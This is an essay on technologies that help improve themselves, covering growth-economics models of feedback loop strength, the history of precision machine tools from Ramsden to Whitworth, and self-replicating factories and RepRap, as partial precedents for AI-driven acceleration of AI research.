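# Technologies that speed up their own development, as partial precedents for AI

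## What it means for a technology to speed up its own development

Engineers build some technologies using earlier versions of the same technology. They cut the parts for new machine tools on older machine tools, and they design new computer chips on computers that run on older chips. This practice is much older than artificial intelligence (AI). It has drawn new attention because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and researchers disagree about how much this will speed it up.

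Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, set out to create such an arrangement. In 1962 he proposed that a team build computer tools and use them in its own work, so that it could build the next set of tools faster. The team pursued the plan for years, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. Forty years later the economist Robin Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, which was published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson wanted to know why the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else, despite its promising method and long head start.

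Engelbart's plan was a feedback loop, in which a technology's output is used to improve the technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that most technologies are arguably part of such a loop, at least through the wider economy. We can therefore infer very little from a loop's existence about how fast a technology will improve.

### Copying, improving and accelerating

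People who say a technology feeds on itself may mean that it helps make more copies of itself, that it helps improve itself, or that its improvement keeps accelerating without outside help. These are separate claims, and each can be true when the next is false.

A nuclear reactor is an example of copying without improvement. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago stacked graphite and uranium into a pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of new splits that each split causes is called k. While k was below 1, the radiation rose each time Fermi drew out the control rod and then levelled off. At the final setting k reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity began to double every two minutes. Yudkowsky uses the story to show that a small step across a threshold can have a large effect. But the neutrons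 did not become better at splitting atoms as the reaction grew. Similarly, a machine that copies itself gives its owner more machines of the same quality. Yudkowsky grants that the analogy with improvement is inexact for this reason, since a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to find a new one each time.

Yudkowsky's example of improvement without acceleration is the optimizing compiler, a program that translates the code people write into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. Suppose a programmer runs such a compiler on its own code and it becomes 20% faster. If the faster compiler can find 20% more improvements in the same time, a second pass brings the total gain to 24%, a third brings it to 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%. The compiler gets better at improving itself, but each pass adds only a fifth as much as the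 one before, so further passes soon add almost nothing.

The claim about acceleration is much harder to meet. Self-sustaining acceleration is improvement that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs, which are things the loop needs but does not itself produce, such as researchers, ore or money. The loop can use these inputs as long as they stay constant. This excludes many historical cases, because a technology may improve at a quickening pace simply because more people work on it every year. Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers on AI often confuse these ideas. Their main example is the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In their model, it might not if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

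### Tools that aid one another

Most tools do little to improve themselves directly. They improve other tools, which improve others in turn, and the benefit may come back after several steps. "Fund UberTool?", a November 2008 blog post by Hanson, describes this process. It says that a type of tool A "aids" a type B if people use A when they improve B. Some of these relations form loops, where A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A. If the loop is short and each tool strongly aids the next, the whole set can improve quickly together. Hanson calls such an episode a storm. Storms usually end soon, and by Hanson's count no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

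Hanson then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering a company called UberTool, which believes it has found a set of tools that are exceptionally good at improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them intensively in private. It will sell a few minor patents, keep the main improvements to itself, and work only on tools that make its own tool developers more productive. It expects to emerge with costs so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Even a very small chance of that might justify the investment. Hanson asks what evidence would persuade an investor that the chance was even that large.

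It is hard to think of any. A firm can show that its tools help one another, since many tools do. But UberTool's tools would have to help one another enough to keep speeding up progress, and do so within the firm, without the stream of improvements that an ordinary firm buys or copies from others. A diagram of which tools help which isn't enough to settle either point, because the size of each effect matters. Growth economics has an equation for this.

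### The growth of ideas as an equation

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, revised an earlier family of models in which research produces ideas and ideas make the economy more productive. In the notation of a later survey by Jones (2004), *Growth and Ideas*, the equation at the centre is:

dA/dt = ν × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, or the level of a technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which research adds to it. L is the number of researchers, and ν (nu) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers contribute. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some researchers duplicate one another's work.

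The exponent φ (phi) represents the feedback, meaning how the ideas already found affect the search for new ones. It combines two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. But people tend to make the most obvious discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones for later, an effect called fishing out. φ is positive if the first effect is stronger and negative if the second is, in which case every discovery slows the next.

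In this equation φ is the loop strength: the percentage rise in the rate of improvement caused by a 1% rise in the level of the technology, with all other inputs constant. The critical value is 1, for a reason that takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose a technology becomes 1% better and, as a result, the yearly improvement also becomes 1% larger. The improvement is then the same percentage of the technology as before, and growth continues at a constant rate. If the yearly improvement rises by less than 1%, it shrinks in proportion to what it is improving. Cunningham and colleagues state the three cases this way:

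- With a loop strength below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the technology advances. Progress continues, but slower than exponentially.
- With a loop strength of exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and progress is exponential. Economists call this a knife-edge, since any small change in the strength upsets it.
- With a loop strength above 1, the growth rate rises as the technology advances, and that is self-sustaining acceleration.

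A worked example shows how much the difference matters and how long it can go unnoticed. If ν × L^λ is 0.1 and A starts at 1, then dA/dt = 0.1 × A^φ, and the technology initially improves at 10% a year whatever the value of φ.

| Loop strength φ | Solution | A after 10 years | A after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 2.72 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 / (1 − 0.05t)² | 4 | infinite |

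After five years the three technologies have reached 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, and an observer with imperfect measurements could easily fail to tell them apart. By the tenth year their growth rates are 6.7%, 10% and 20%, and from then on they diverge widely. With φ at 1.5, A first doubles in 5.9 years, then in 4.1, then in 2.9, then in 2.1. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

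Nobody expects a real technology to become infinitely good in year 20. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord interprets such an infinity as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that date. The curve may still describe a long stretch of real progress before that progress levels off, as exponential curves describe the early growth of many things that later plateau. Ord also points to the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. The doublings can get closer together without limit only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every new version of a machine takes at least a month to design and build, the curve cannot reach infinity on any date, however large the improvements become.

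A quantity can grow at an ever-increasing rate without reaching infinity in finite time. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A × log(A), the loop strength is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as A grows. The growth rate rises forever and A eventually exceeds any exponential, but A is finite on every date. Doubting that a technology could reach infinity is therefore not by itself a reason to doubt that it could accelerate.

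The threshold of k = 1 for Fermi's pile is different from a loop strength of 1. The pile's k of 1.0006 was above its threshold, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes, which is ordinary exponential growth and corresponds to a loop strength of exactly 1. Crossing k = 1 took the pile from dying away to steady doubling. Crossing a loop strength of 1 is much more demanding, because it requires a technology's growth to go from slowing to accelerating.

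The estimated loop strength also depends on how performance is measured. Using the square of a machine's speed instead of the speed itself changes the estimate but keeps it on the same side of 1. Using the number of times the speed has doubled can move it to the other side of 1, because exponential growth in speed is linear growth in doublings. A loop strength of 0.6 for one technology and 0.4 for another is therefore little evidence that the first has the stronger loop, unless performance is measured in similar ways for both.

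### Why growth can be steady when the loop is weak

Jones revised older models that in effect set φ at 1. In those models, the growth rate depends on the number of researchers, so a country that keeps adding researchers should see its growth rate climb. The industrialized countries added a great many researchers in the twentieth century, but their growth rates did not climb accordingly, so Jones concluded that φ had to be below 1.

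If φ is below 1, ideas can grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. In the simplest version of the model, with λ at 1, the long-run growth rate of ideas is n / (1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With φ at 0.5 and 1% more researchers each year, ideas grow by 2% a year, twice the rate if φ were zero. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the growth rate would fall, so the loop speeds up growth but depends on an outside input that keeps growing.

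Long runs of exponential progress in the historical record seem to come far more often from a loop with a strength below 1 and a growing research effort than from a loop with a strength of 1, although the two can look alike. Cunningham and colleagues report, from earlier measurements, that the loop strength is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

### Loops with several steps

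Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop with more than one step by multiplying the strengths of its links. A link's strength is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in the thing before it. If each link in Hanson's ring of four tools has a strength of 0.8, each tool aids the next quite well, but the ring as a whole has a strength of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.41. If three links have a strength of 1 and the fourth has a strength of 0.1, the ring's strength is 0.1. When links are below 1, each extra link weakens the ring, which is one reason short rings are more favourable to a storm than long ones. Another reason is that each trip around a short ring takes less time.

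(Strictly, a simple product gives the strength when only one thing in the loop builds up over time. Where several things do, as with four separate tools, the calculation uses a matrix. For a single ring without side branches the dividing line is the same: the tools accelerate together if the product of the links is above 1.)

A technology can also speed up its own improvement by more than one route, and the strengths of the routes add up. Suppose existing ideas help researchers directly with a strength of 0.4. Suppose also that a 1% better technology gives researchers 0.5% better instruments, and that 1% better instruments speed up the research by 0.8%. The route through the instruments then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the total is 0.8. If both links in that route strengthen to 0.9, its strength rises to 0.81 and the total to 1.21, although neither route reaches 1 alone. Someone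 who studies only one loop and finds it weak may therefore miss an acceleration that several loops sustain together.

The links can change in strength, and in practice they often weaken. Cunningham and colleagues consider a computation with two necessary parts, where the technology helps to improve only one. If each part starts at half of the total cost and the improved part becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from 1 to 0.505, and further work on that part saves almost nothing. The other part has become a bottleneck, an input that others cannot replace and whose scarcity sets the pace of the whole. A loop with a bottleneck can accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Hanson's storms, which grow quickly and soon run out, look very much like growth spurts.

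### The return to research

Measuring φ directly is hard because it requires separating the effects of better technology and more researchers, which have grown together. The return to research avoids this problem. It is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it, where research effort is the combined input of people, equipment and computation.

To see what the ratio contains, write R for research effort in place of L in the Jones equation and divide both sides by A. The growth rate of the technology is then ν × R^λ / A^(1−φ). If that growth rate is constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction must be growing equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, g_R, and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of the technology, g_A. Setting the two equal gives:

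g_A / g_R = λ / (1 − φ)

Historians and economists can therefore often estimate the combined effect of duplicated work and harder discoveries from two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues apply this method to algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation is needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability. They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled every year. Expressed as continuous growth rates, both are ln 3, or about 1.1, so the return to research is 1.

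The growth of research effort is usually the harder of the two to measure, because the inputs grow at different speeds. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending. If a laboratory spends 60% of its budget on staff, whose number grows by 5% a year, and 40% on equipment, whose quantity grows by 10% a year, its research effort grows by 7% a year. If its product improves by 3.5% a year, the return to research is 3.5 / 7, or 0.5. Without a breakdown of spending, one can subtract the growth in input prices from the growth in total research spending.

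The shortcut is exact only while the technology grows at a steady rate, so it is least accurate during a period of acceleration, when it would be most useful. It also assumes that the counted research produced all of the progress. If a machine improved partly because another industry began to supply better steel, and nobody counted the work that went into the steel, the estimated return to research will be too high.

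The return to research measures how much more effort improves a technology, but a loop also requires the better technology to add to that effort, for example by doing some of the researchers' work. Acceleration then sustains itself if the return to research, multiplied by the percentage rise in effort from a 1% better technology, is greater than 1. At a return of 0.5, a 1% better technology must add more than 2% to research effort. Using this kind of test, Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that AI was below the threshold, with each point on a capability index adding about 9% to research productivity when self-sustaining acceleration would require 15%.

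### Four questions for a historical case

For any particular technology, the questions are what it contributed to its own improvement, how large that contribution was, what had to come from outside, and what slowed or ended the feedback loop. They do not always have numerical answers, but they apply to lathes, printing presses and computers, and also to Engelbart's laboratory.

Engelbart's team built software and equipment for handling text, sharing documents and working together, and used them to develop further tools. Yudkowsky guesses that a computer of the time gave an advantage of perhaps 10% on some kinds of problem. Computers did nothing to help with much of the work of advancing computers, and a tool such as the mouse could not design its own successor. The team depended on outside funding and, on Hanson's account, on the thousands of small insights that make a tool effective. It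 could not have bought these insights, which usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tool. The team's work ended in the early 1970s, when Engelbart lost most of the funding and the team dispersed.

Because the funding was lost, it is impossible to say how far the loop would have run. Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that it was not close to taking off, but they give different reasons, which have different implications. One is that the tools did too little of the work, in which case a tool that did nearly all of it might behave quite differently. The other is that good tools need a whole community's experience, so a small team with even a very capable tool would still have to wait for the rest of the world to gain that experience.

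## Machines that make machines, from the screw-cutting lathe to self-replicators

Machine tools shape metal, mostly by cutting it. The most familiar is the lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting edge. Mechanics have used machine tools to build better machine tools for more than two centuries, so this feedback loop is much older than Engelbart's.

Lathes became more accurate from one generation to the next because mechanics found ways to make a part more accurate than the machine that cut it. Without such methods, accuracy should fall with each generation. If the bed of a lathe is slightly bent, the parts it cuts will be slightly wrong, and a second lathe built from those parts will have the first one's errors as well as some of its own.

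### Ramsden's dividing engine

Eighteenth-century navigators measured the height of the sun and stars with octants and sextants, which have a finely divided curved scale. Somebody had to divide the first such scale by hand and eye. The ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica says that few people in any generation could do this well, but that copying an existing scale was comparatively easy.

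Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument maker, set out to divide one wheel very accurately and then use a machine to copy its divisions onto any number of sextants. *Jesse Ramsden* in Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, dates the first version of this machine to about 1766. It had a 30-inch wheel and errors of up to three arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Ramsden finished a second version in 1774, with a 45-inch wheel and a claimed error of less than one arcsecond.

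The 1797 encyclopedia article *Ramsden's Machine* reprints Ramsden's sworn description of the second machine. Its wheel had 2,160 teeth around the rim, which meshed with a screw. One turn of the screw moved the wheel by one tooth, or a sixth of a degree. The operator fixed a sextant to the wheel, turned the screw by a set amount, drew a line, and turned the screw again. This reduced the effect of the operator's mistakes, since turning the screw a sixtieth of a turn too far moved the line by only ten arcseconds.

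The hard part was cutting 2,160 equal teeth without a machine that could already do so. Ramsden first divided a circle on the wheel by hand into five parts, divided each of those into three, and then halved the results four times, which gave 240 divisions of nine teeth each. As a check, he divided a second circle by repeated halving alone and could see no difference between the two. He then pressed a hardened screw, notched so that it cut like a saw, against the rim. After every nine turns he released the screw and realigned it with the next mark. If the rim had been a whole tooth too long for the screw, an error of 600 arcseconds, realigning at 240 marks would have split this into 240 separate errors of 2.5 arcseconds.

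Finally, Ramsden left the screw engaged and ran the wheel round about 300 times. He reported that the inequalities between neighbouring teeth "soon corrected themselves". The screw always touched several teeth at once, and the group it touched kept changing, so it wore the differences down.

At the rim of a 45-inch wheel, one arcsecond is about a ten-thousandth of an inch. According to Grace's Guide, Ramsden apparently achieved this accuracy with hand-held tools on a wooden lathe. Averaging over many teeth made the wheel more accurate than any of the tools used to make it.

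Ramsden also showed that a machine need not pass on an error its user has measured. The lathe that cut his engine's screw used a guide screw whose threads were 1% out. Grace's Guide explains that Ramsden connected the two screws through gears with 198 and 200 teeth, whose ratio is 0.99, and so removed the error from the new screw.

### Maudslay's lathe

Accurate screws were useful well beyond sextants because a screw can move a cutting tool by a small, exact distance. Henry Maudslay, who opened a workshop in London in the late 1790s, became the best-known maker of them. *Henry Maudslay* (1916), Joseph Roe's account as reprinted by Today in Science History, begins with screws that Maudslay made without copying an earlier one. He pressed a crescent-shaped knife, set at a precise slant, into a turning cylinder of wood or soft metal. The slanted blade pushed the cylinder along as it turned, cutting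 a thread. Maudslay made hundreds of screws this way and used the best of them to build a lathe.

The lathe combined three parts, all of which had forerunners. The slide rest is a carriage that holds the cutting tool, which turners had usually held by hand, and moves it along the bed of the lathe. The lead screw is a long screw that drives the carriage. Change gears are interchangeable wheels that connect the lead screw to the spindle turning the work, so that the screw and spindle rotate in a fixed ratio.

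Maudslay's lathe of about 1800 had a lead screw with 30 threads to the inch. If the lead screw and the work turn at the same speed, the tool advances a thirtieth of an inch per turn and cuts another screw with 30 threads to the inch. If a 15-tooth gear drives a 50-tooth gear, the lead screw turns at 0.3 times the speed of the work, and the new screw has 100 threads to the inch. With 28 gears, Maudslay could cut many different threads using one lead screw.

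Battison (1966), in *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, points out that the gears of Maudslay's earlier lathe are lost and that the lathe may have had only one gear ratio. Its lead screw was easy to remove, which suggests that Maudslay cut different threads by changing the screw rather than the gears.

Battison also divides machines of this kind into those that generate accuracy and those that only transfer it. A German manuscript of about 1483 shows a wooden lathe whose threaded spindle travels through a nut, carrying the work past a fixed tool. Every point the tool cuts is the same distance from the work's axis, so the result is a true cylinder even if the carpenter built the frame roughly. In Maudslay's lathe, the tool travels along separate bars, and if these are not parallel to the spindle, the lathe cuts a cone. Battison therefore says that it "can only transfer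 to the work whatever accuracy is built into it".

Both lathes copy the thread spacing of the lead screw, so if its threads are 0.1% too far apart, so are those of every screw it cuts. To make a more accurate screw, the mechanic had to intervene between one screw and the next. Grace's Guide's *Henry Maudslay* quotes the nineteenth-century writer Charles Holtzapffel, who said that Maudslay made screws by several methods, picked the most suitable screw, and used it as the guide screw of a new lathe. That lathe could then cut long steel screws to the standard of the best screw rather than the average one.

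One of the resulting screws was five feet long, with 50 threads to the inch, and ran in a twelve-inch nut that gripped 600 threads at once. Such a long nut averages errors much as Ramsden's cutting screw did. If the threads' errors were independent, averaging over 600 of them would reduce the error by a factor of about 24, the square root of 600. Averaging does not reduce an error that builds up steadily along the screw, so the mechanic has to measure that error and cancel it with gears.

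Maudslay's customers used this screw to divide the scales of astronomical and measuring instruments. Better screws therefore led to better scales, which could reveal faults in screws. This is a short ring of tools in Hanson's sense, though a mechanic had to do some of the work at every step.

### Whitworth's three plates

A lathe or planing machine also needs flat surfaces for its carriage to slide along. A mechanic can check a surface by laying it against one known to be flat, but somebody had to make the first flat surface with nothing to check it against.

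Joseph Whitworth, who worked for Maudslay before opening a tool works in Manchester in 1833, used three iron plates to make flat surfaces. In an account reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, he describes coating one plate thinly with colour and rubbing another against it. The colour came off on the high spots, which he scraped off by hand. He repeated this until the colour spread evenly. Two plates can fit each other without being flat, because one may bulge by exactly as much as the other is hollow. He therefore also worked each of them against a third plate, until every pair fitted.

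A little algebra shows why that is enough. Let a, b and c be the heights by which the three plates bulge at the centre, with a hollow counted as negative. The first two plates fit if a = −b, and the second and third fit if b = −c. Together these give a = c. But the first and third also have to fit, so a = −c. The only number equal to its own negative is zero, so all three plates are flat. (A slight twist can survive this test, since two plates twisted the same way fit face to face. Turning one of them by a right angle exposes it.)

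The accuracy comes from comparing the three plates with one another, without using an already flat object at any point. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, calls this the only way to originate a true plane and adds that any one of the three finished plates can then be copied to make more.

Whitworth did not invent the method. James Nasmyth, who had worked for Maudslay, recalled that Maudslay's men already made plates in threes and kept them on their benches. He called it an old mechanical trick. Whitworth described the move from grinding to scraping as his own first step, but Nasmyth remembered Maudslay's men finishing their plates with steel scrapers too.

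### How much accuracy improved

Nasmyth also remembered a bench micrometer, nicknamed the Lord Chancellor, that Maudslay used to settle disputes about size. It could show a difference of a thousandth of an inch, which Nasmyth thought was much finer than engineers then needed. In the 1840s Whitworth built a machine that could register a millionth of an inch. A wheel with 250 marks turned a screw, which turned a 200-tooth gear, which turned a second screw with 20 threads to the inch, so each mark on the wheel represented 1/(250 × 200 × 20), or one millionth, of an inch. According to a description on Research Press, the user placed a small metal piece between the object and the end of the machine. Moving the wheel by one mark was enough to change whether the piece stayed up or fell under its own weight.

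That was the smallest difference the machine could detect, and nobody could yet make parts that precisely. Ordinary factories took another century to approach that precision. According to Wonders of World Engineering, the steel gauge blocks that the Swedish engineer Carl Edward Johansson sold in the early twentieth century were within two parts in a million of their stated size. By 1944, Scientific American's *Precision for Every Plant* was describing production-line tolerances of a millionth of an inch, with measuring equipment that even the smallest plant could afford.

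Later progress was faster. Ingenia's *Fabrication and uses of Ultra-Precision Surfaces* estimates that errors in high-precision engineering fell from about a micrometre to about a nanometre in fifty years, a thousandfold improvement, or about 15% a year. The loop alone does not explain the faster pace, because toolmakers also gained lasers, electronics and computers in those decades, none of which came from machine tools. Ingenia also notes that manufacturers must be able to measure five to ten times more finely than they make, so accurate manufacturing always depends on a second technology, measurement, that is more precise.

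More precise work also costs more. *Precision in Machining* (Soons and Yaniv, 1995), a report for the US standards institute, puts the cost of the finest ground and polished surface at 20 times that of a roughly turned one. The finer surface is also 250 times smoother, so cost rises more slowly than precision. Tighter tolerances can pay for themselves during assembly, since parts that fit the first time need no filing.

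### The mechanics and their customers

The tools clearly helped, but their history suggests that progress depended on other things much of the time. The lathe in the German manuscript already had a screw-driven slide for setting the tool, and a French book of 1569 illustrated slides separate from the spindle. More than two hundred years passed between that book and Maudslay, which should have been enough time if better lathes had led to better lathes without much help. Battison credits the change to the expansion of industry, which by the late eighteenth century had created demand for machines that could do more kinds of work.

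Particular customers paid for many of the advances. The commissioners of longitude, a British government body concerned with navigation, gave Ramsden £615 for the dividing engine and the right to publish it. Maudslay worked from 1800 to 1808 on the Royal Navy's order for machines to make pulley blocks, and this order established his workshop's reputation. The most important use of John Wilkinson's boring machine was to make cylinders for James Watt's steam engines.

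Ramsden's engine replaced the skill of dividing sextants but left the skill of building engines as scarce as before. As a condition of the money, Ramsden had to publish full details and teach up to ten people to make and use the engine, but Grace's Guide concludes that very few craftsmen had the ability and patience to repeat the work. The finished engine could divide a sextant in about half an hour, and Museo Galileo says that even an unskilled worker could do this accurately. British firms were still using engines of Ramsden's type in the 1950s.

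Maudslay's skills spread mainly through his workmen. Whitworth, Nasmyth, Richard Roberts and Joseph Clement all worked in his shop before becoming leading toolmakers, and Roe's chapter in Today in Science History credits Maudslay's former workmen with keeping English toolmakers ahead of the world for fifty years.

American figures give some idea of how much the human effort grew. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) compares the number of patents for metal-cutting lathes with employment. American firms had almost no machine tools in 1820 and about 1,050,000 in 1930.

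| Period | Lathe patents a year | Machinists | Patents per 10,000 machinists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1846–56 | 4.4 | 33,700 | 1.3 |
| 1870–71 | 24.5 | 54,800 | 4.5 |
| 1890–91 | 54.0 | 186,800 | 2.9 |
| 1920–21 | 91.5 | 839,600 | 1.1 |

The last column, calculated from Thomson's figures, rises until 1870 and then falls by three quarters. Between 1870 and 1920 the number of machinists grew fifteenfold and the number of patents less than fourfold. Patents are a crude measure, because some are worth far more than others and most machinists were not trying to invent anything. But a strong loop should have made each machinist more inventive as the tools improved, and the figures after 1870 don't show this. They seem more consistent with a loop strength below 1 and a growing outside input.

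The history of a single factory also shows how much each change in production methods raised productivity. *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (Bohn, 2005) draws on a history of the Italian gunmaker Beretta, which has made much the same product since about 1500. Between 1810 and 1987, the firm adopted six new systems of production in turn. Machine tools raised productivity fourfold, and special-purpose machines with interchangeable parts raised it threefold. Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which broke work into timed and standardized steps, tripled it again. Statistical quality control raised it by half, and two generations of computer control each tripled it.

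Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 486. The two systems built around machine tools account for a factor of 12, and the rest came with new ways of organizing work, statistics and computers. Even the factor of 12 overstates the tools' contribution, since Beretta had to reorganize its workers and factory each time to make use of the machines. The share of work spent on correcting faulty parts fell from 80% under the first system to 0.5% under the last.

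### Solutions that travelled between industries

Customers brought toolmakers technical problems as well as money. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, the economist Rosenberg (1963) studied how solutions found for one product spread to others. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles have different uses, but their makers all had to drill, mill, turn and grind metal precisely. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. Toolmakers sold to all these industries, so they could solve a problem for one and sell the solution to the others.

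The American gun industry developed the milling machine, which cuts metal with a rotating toothed wheel. By 1880, milling machines made up more than a quarter of the machines in some arms factories. Brown and Sharpe, a toolmaker in Rhode Island, built a more versatile version in 1862 because a musket maker needed a better way to cut the spiral grooves of drills. Machine shops everywhere used drills, so the new version also improved the making of machine tools.

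By 1856, sewing-machine makers had adopted the gunmakers' method of forging parts in shaped dies. Colonel Albert Pope built his first bicycles in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. Bicycles needed ball bearings, and only grinding could make the hardened steel balls round and equal in size. This demand led to better grinding machines, which carmakers later needed too. Lathes developed for bicycle hubs were later used to make crankpins for locomotives. After 1900, the car industry became the toolmakers' largest customer, buying 25 to 30% of their output.

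Machine tools contributed to their own improvement mainly through the other industries that used them. Toolmakers could never have been more than a tiny market for their own machines. Soons and Yaniv put American shipments of metal-cutting machine tools at $2.1 billion in 1991, out of more than $1 trillion for all the industries that make goods from separate parts. Each new industry brought a new problem and money to solve it that toolmakers' own demand could not have supplied. This made the toolmakers' progress faster but also tied it to the arrival of new customers.

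Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry*, found that the same pattern holds for computing where the main customer is a technologist, who can treat the problem as purely technical. It does not hold in the commercial markets where computing has created most of its value. A bank or shop that buys computers also has to invent new ways of doing business, and a supplier cannot pass these on to the next customer as easily as a toolmaker can pass on a method of grinding steel.

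### Closure and self-copying machines

Ramsden's engine could not make another engine, but a whole workshop can come closer to reproducing its own equipment. One of Maudslay and Field's apprentices recalled that the firm had built nearly all of its own lathes, although it still needed iron from elsewhere and men to do the work. The share of its own parts, materials and assembly work that a machine can supply is called its closure. A machine or group of machines with 100% closure would need only raw materials and energy from outside.

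Writers imagined machines that reproduce long before anyone could design one. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) distinguish machines that only copy themselves from those that can also evolve and those that can make other goods. They credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the first substantial theory of such machines, which covered all three abilities.

In the late 1940s von Neumann faced a puzzle much like the one about accuracy. A machine that builds another must contain a plan of it and the equipment to carry out the plan, so it seemingly must be more complicated than what it builds. Complexity should then fall with every generation. The plan also cannot include a copy of itself, since that copy would have to include another, and so on without end.

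Von Neumann's answer was to use the plan twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy. One part of the machine, the universal constructor, reads a description on a tape and builds whatever it describes from a stock of components. A second part copies the tape without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and then puts the new tape into the new machine. If the tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, the result is a second machine with its own tape that can repeat the process. If someone adds the description of another product to the tape, the machine makes that as well. Living cells also use DNA in these two ways, which biologists worked out some years later.

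Von Neumann solved the logical problem of self-replication but not the practical one. His constructor could assemble a complete copy of itself from a supply of finished components, but it could not make those components or their materials.

### The lunar factory and the last few per cent

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group considered what a real self-replicating factory would require. Rockets would carry a seed factory of about 100 tonnes to the Moon. Its machines would mine the lunar soil, refine it, make parts and assemble them, and would complete a copy of the whole factory in about a year. The group thought the factory could supply 90 to 96% of its own materials and parts. The rest, which engineers call vitamins, would come from Earth, mostly as light items that are hard to make, such as computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

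With full closure and a copying time of one year, the number of factories doubles annually, so one factory becomes 1,024 after ten years, with a total mass of about 102,000 tonnes. As in Fermi's pile, only the number of units grows. That number has a loop strength of 1, since 1% more factories build 1% more new ones each year, while the quality of the design has a loop strength of zero, because copying doesn't change the design.

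Copying errors might change a self-replicating factory, as mutations change living things. Taylor and Dorin observe that designers of such factories usually regard this evolution as a danger to prevent. People disagree about whether they could prevent it. The computer scientist Perry Metzger argued that selection is unavoidable wherever competitors for limited resources can pass on their characteristics. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a blog post, replies that the strength of the selection matters, not just whether there is any.

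Imports affect growth more than their small share suggests. Suppose rockets can deliver at most 100 tonnes of imports a year. At 96% closure, each new factory needs 4 tonnes, so the rockets can support at most 25 new factories a year. The number of factories keeps doubling until 25 are being added each year, and then grows by 25 a year.

| Closure | Imports per factory | Most new factories a year | Factories after 10 years | Factories after 20 years |
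|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10 | 76 | 176 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 25 | 157 | 407 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 100 | 428 | 1,428 |
| 100% | none | no limit | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Raising closure from 90% to 99% gives about eight times as many factories after 20 years, while raising it from 99% to 100% gives more than seven hundred times as many. Even small imports are a bottleneck, because exponential growth eventually uses up any fixed supply.

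The final step is the hardest, because a factory that makes its own vitamins needs more equipment, which it must also be able to copy. Suppose a 100-tonne factory imports 4 tonnes of chips for each copy. Its owners add a 50-tonne chip plant to replace those imports, but the factory can make only 80% of the plant's parts. Each copy now weighs 150 tonnes and needs 10 tonnes of imports, so closure has fallen from 96% to about 93%. Adding equipment helps only if its own missing parts weigh less than the imports it replaces. This condition is easy to meet for steel beams, which make up much of the mass and need only simple machinery, but much harder to meet for chips, which weigh almost nothing and need some of the most elaborate machinery in the world.

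### RepRap

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, started a more modest attempt in 2005. RepRap is a 3D printer, which builds objects by laying down melted plastic in thin layers, and Bowyer designed it to print as many of its own parts as possible. The first model, Darwin, produced a working copy in 2008. Not counting nuts and bolts, it could print about half of its parts, mostly the plastic brackets and corners that held the rest together. The builder had to buy the steel rods, motors, electronics and heated nozzle, as well as the plastic, and assemble the machine by hand.

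Counting parts therefore overstates Darwin's closure. The printed half would have been the easier half to buy from other suppliers, and much of the printer's accuracy came from the bought rods and motors. In Battison's terms, Darwin transferred accuracy that other factories had generated.

RepRap improved quickly. Bowyer's team gave the plans away, so anyone who built a printer could alter the design, print the altered parts and publish the result. The next model, Mendel, appeared in 2009 and was smaller, lighter and easier to assemble. Darwin owners could print Mendel's plastic parts on their own machines, which made the new model cheap to try, but people still designed it.

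## Coal, steam and iron as suppliers to one another

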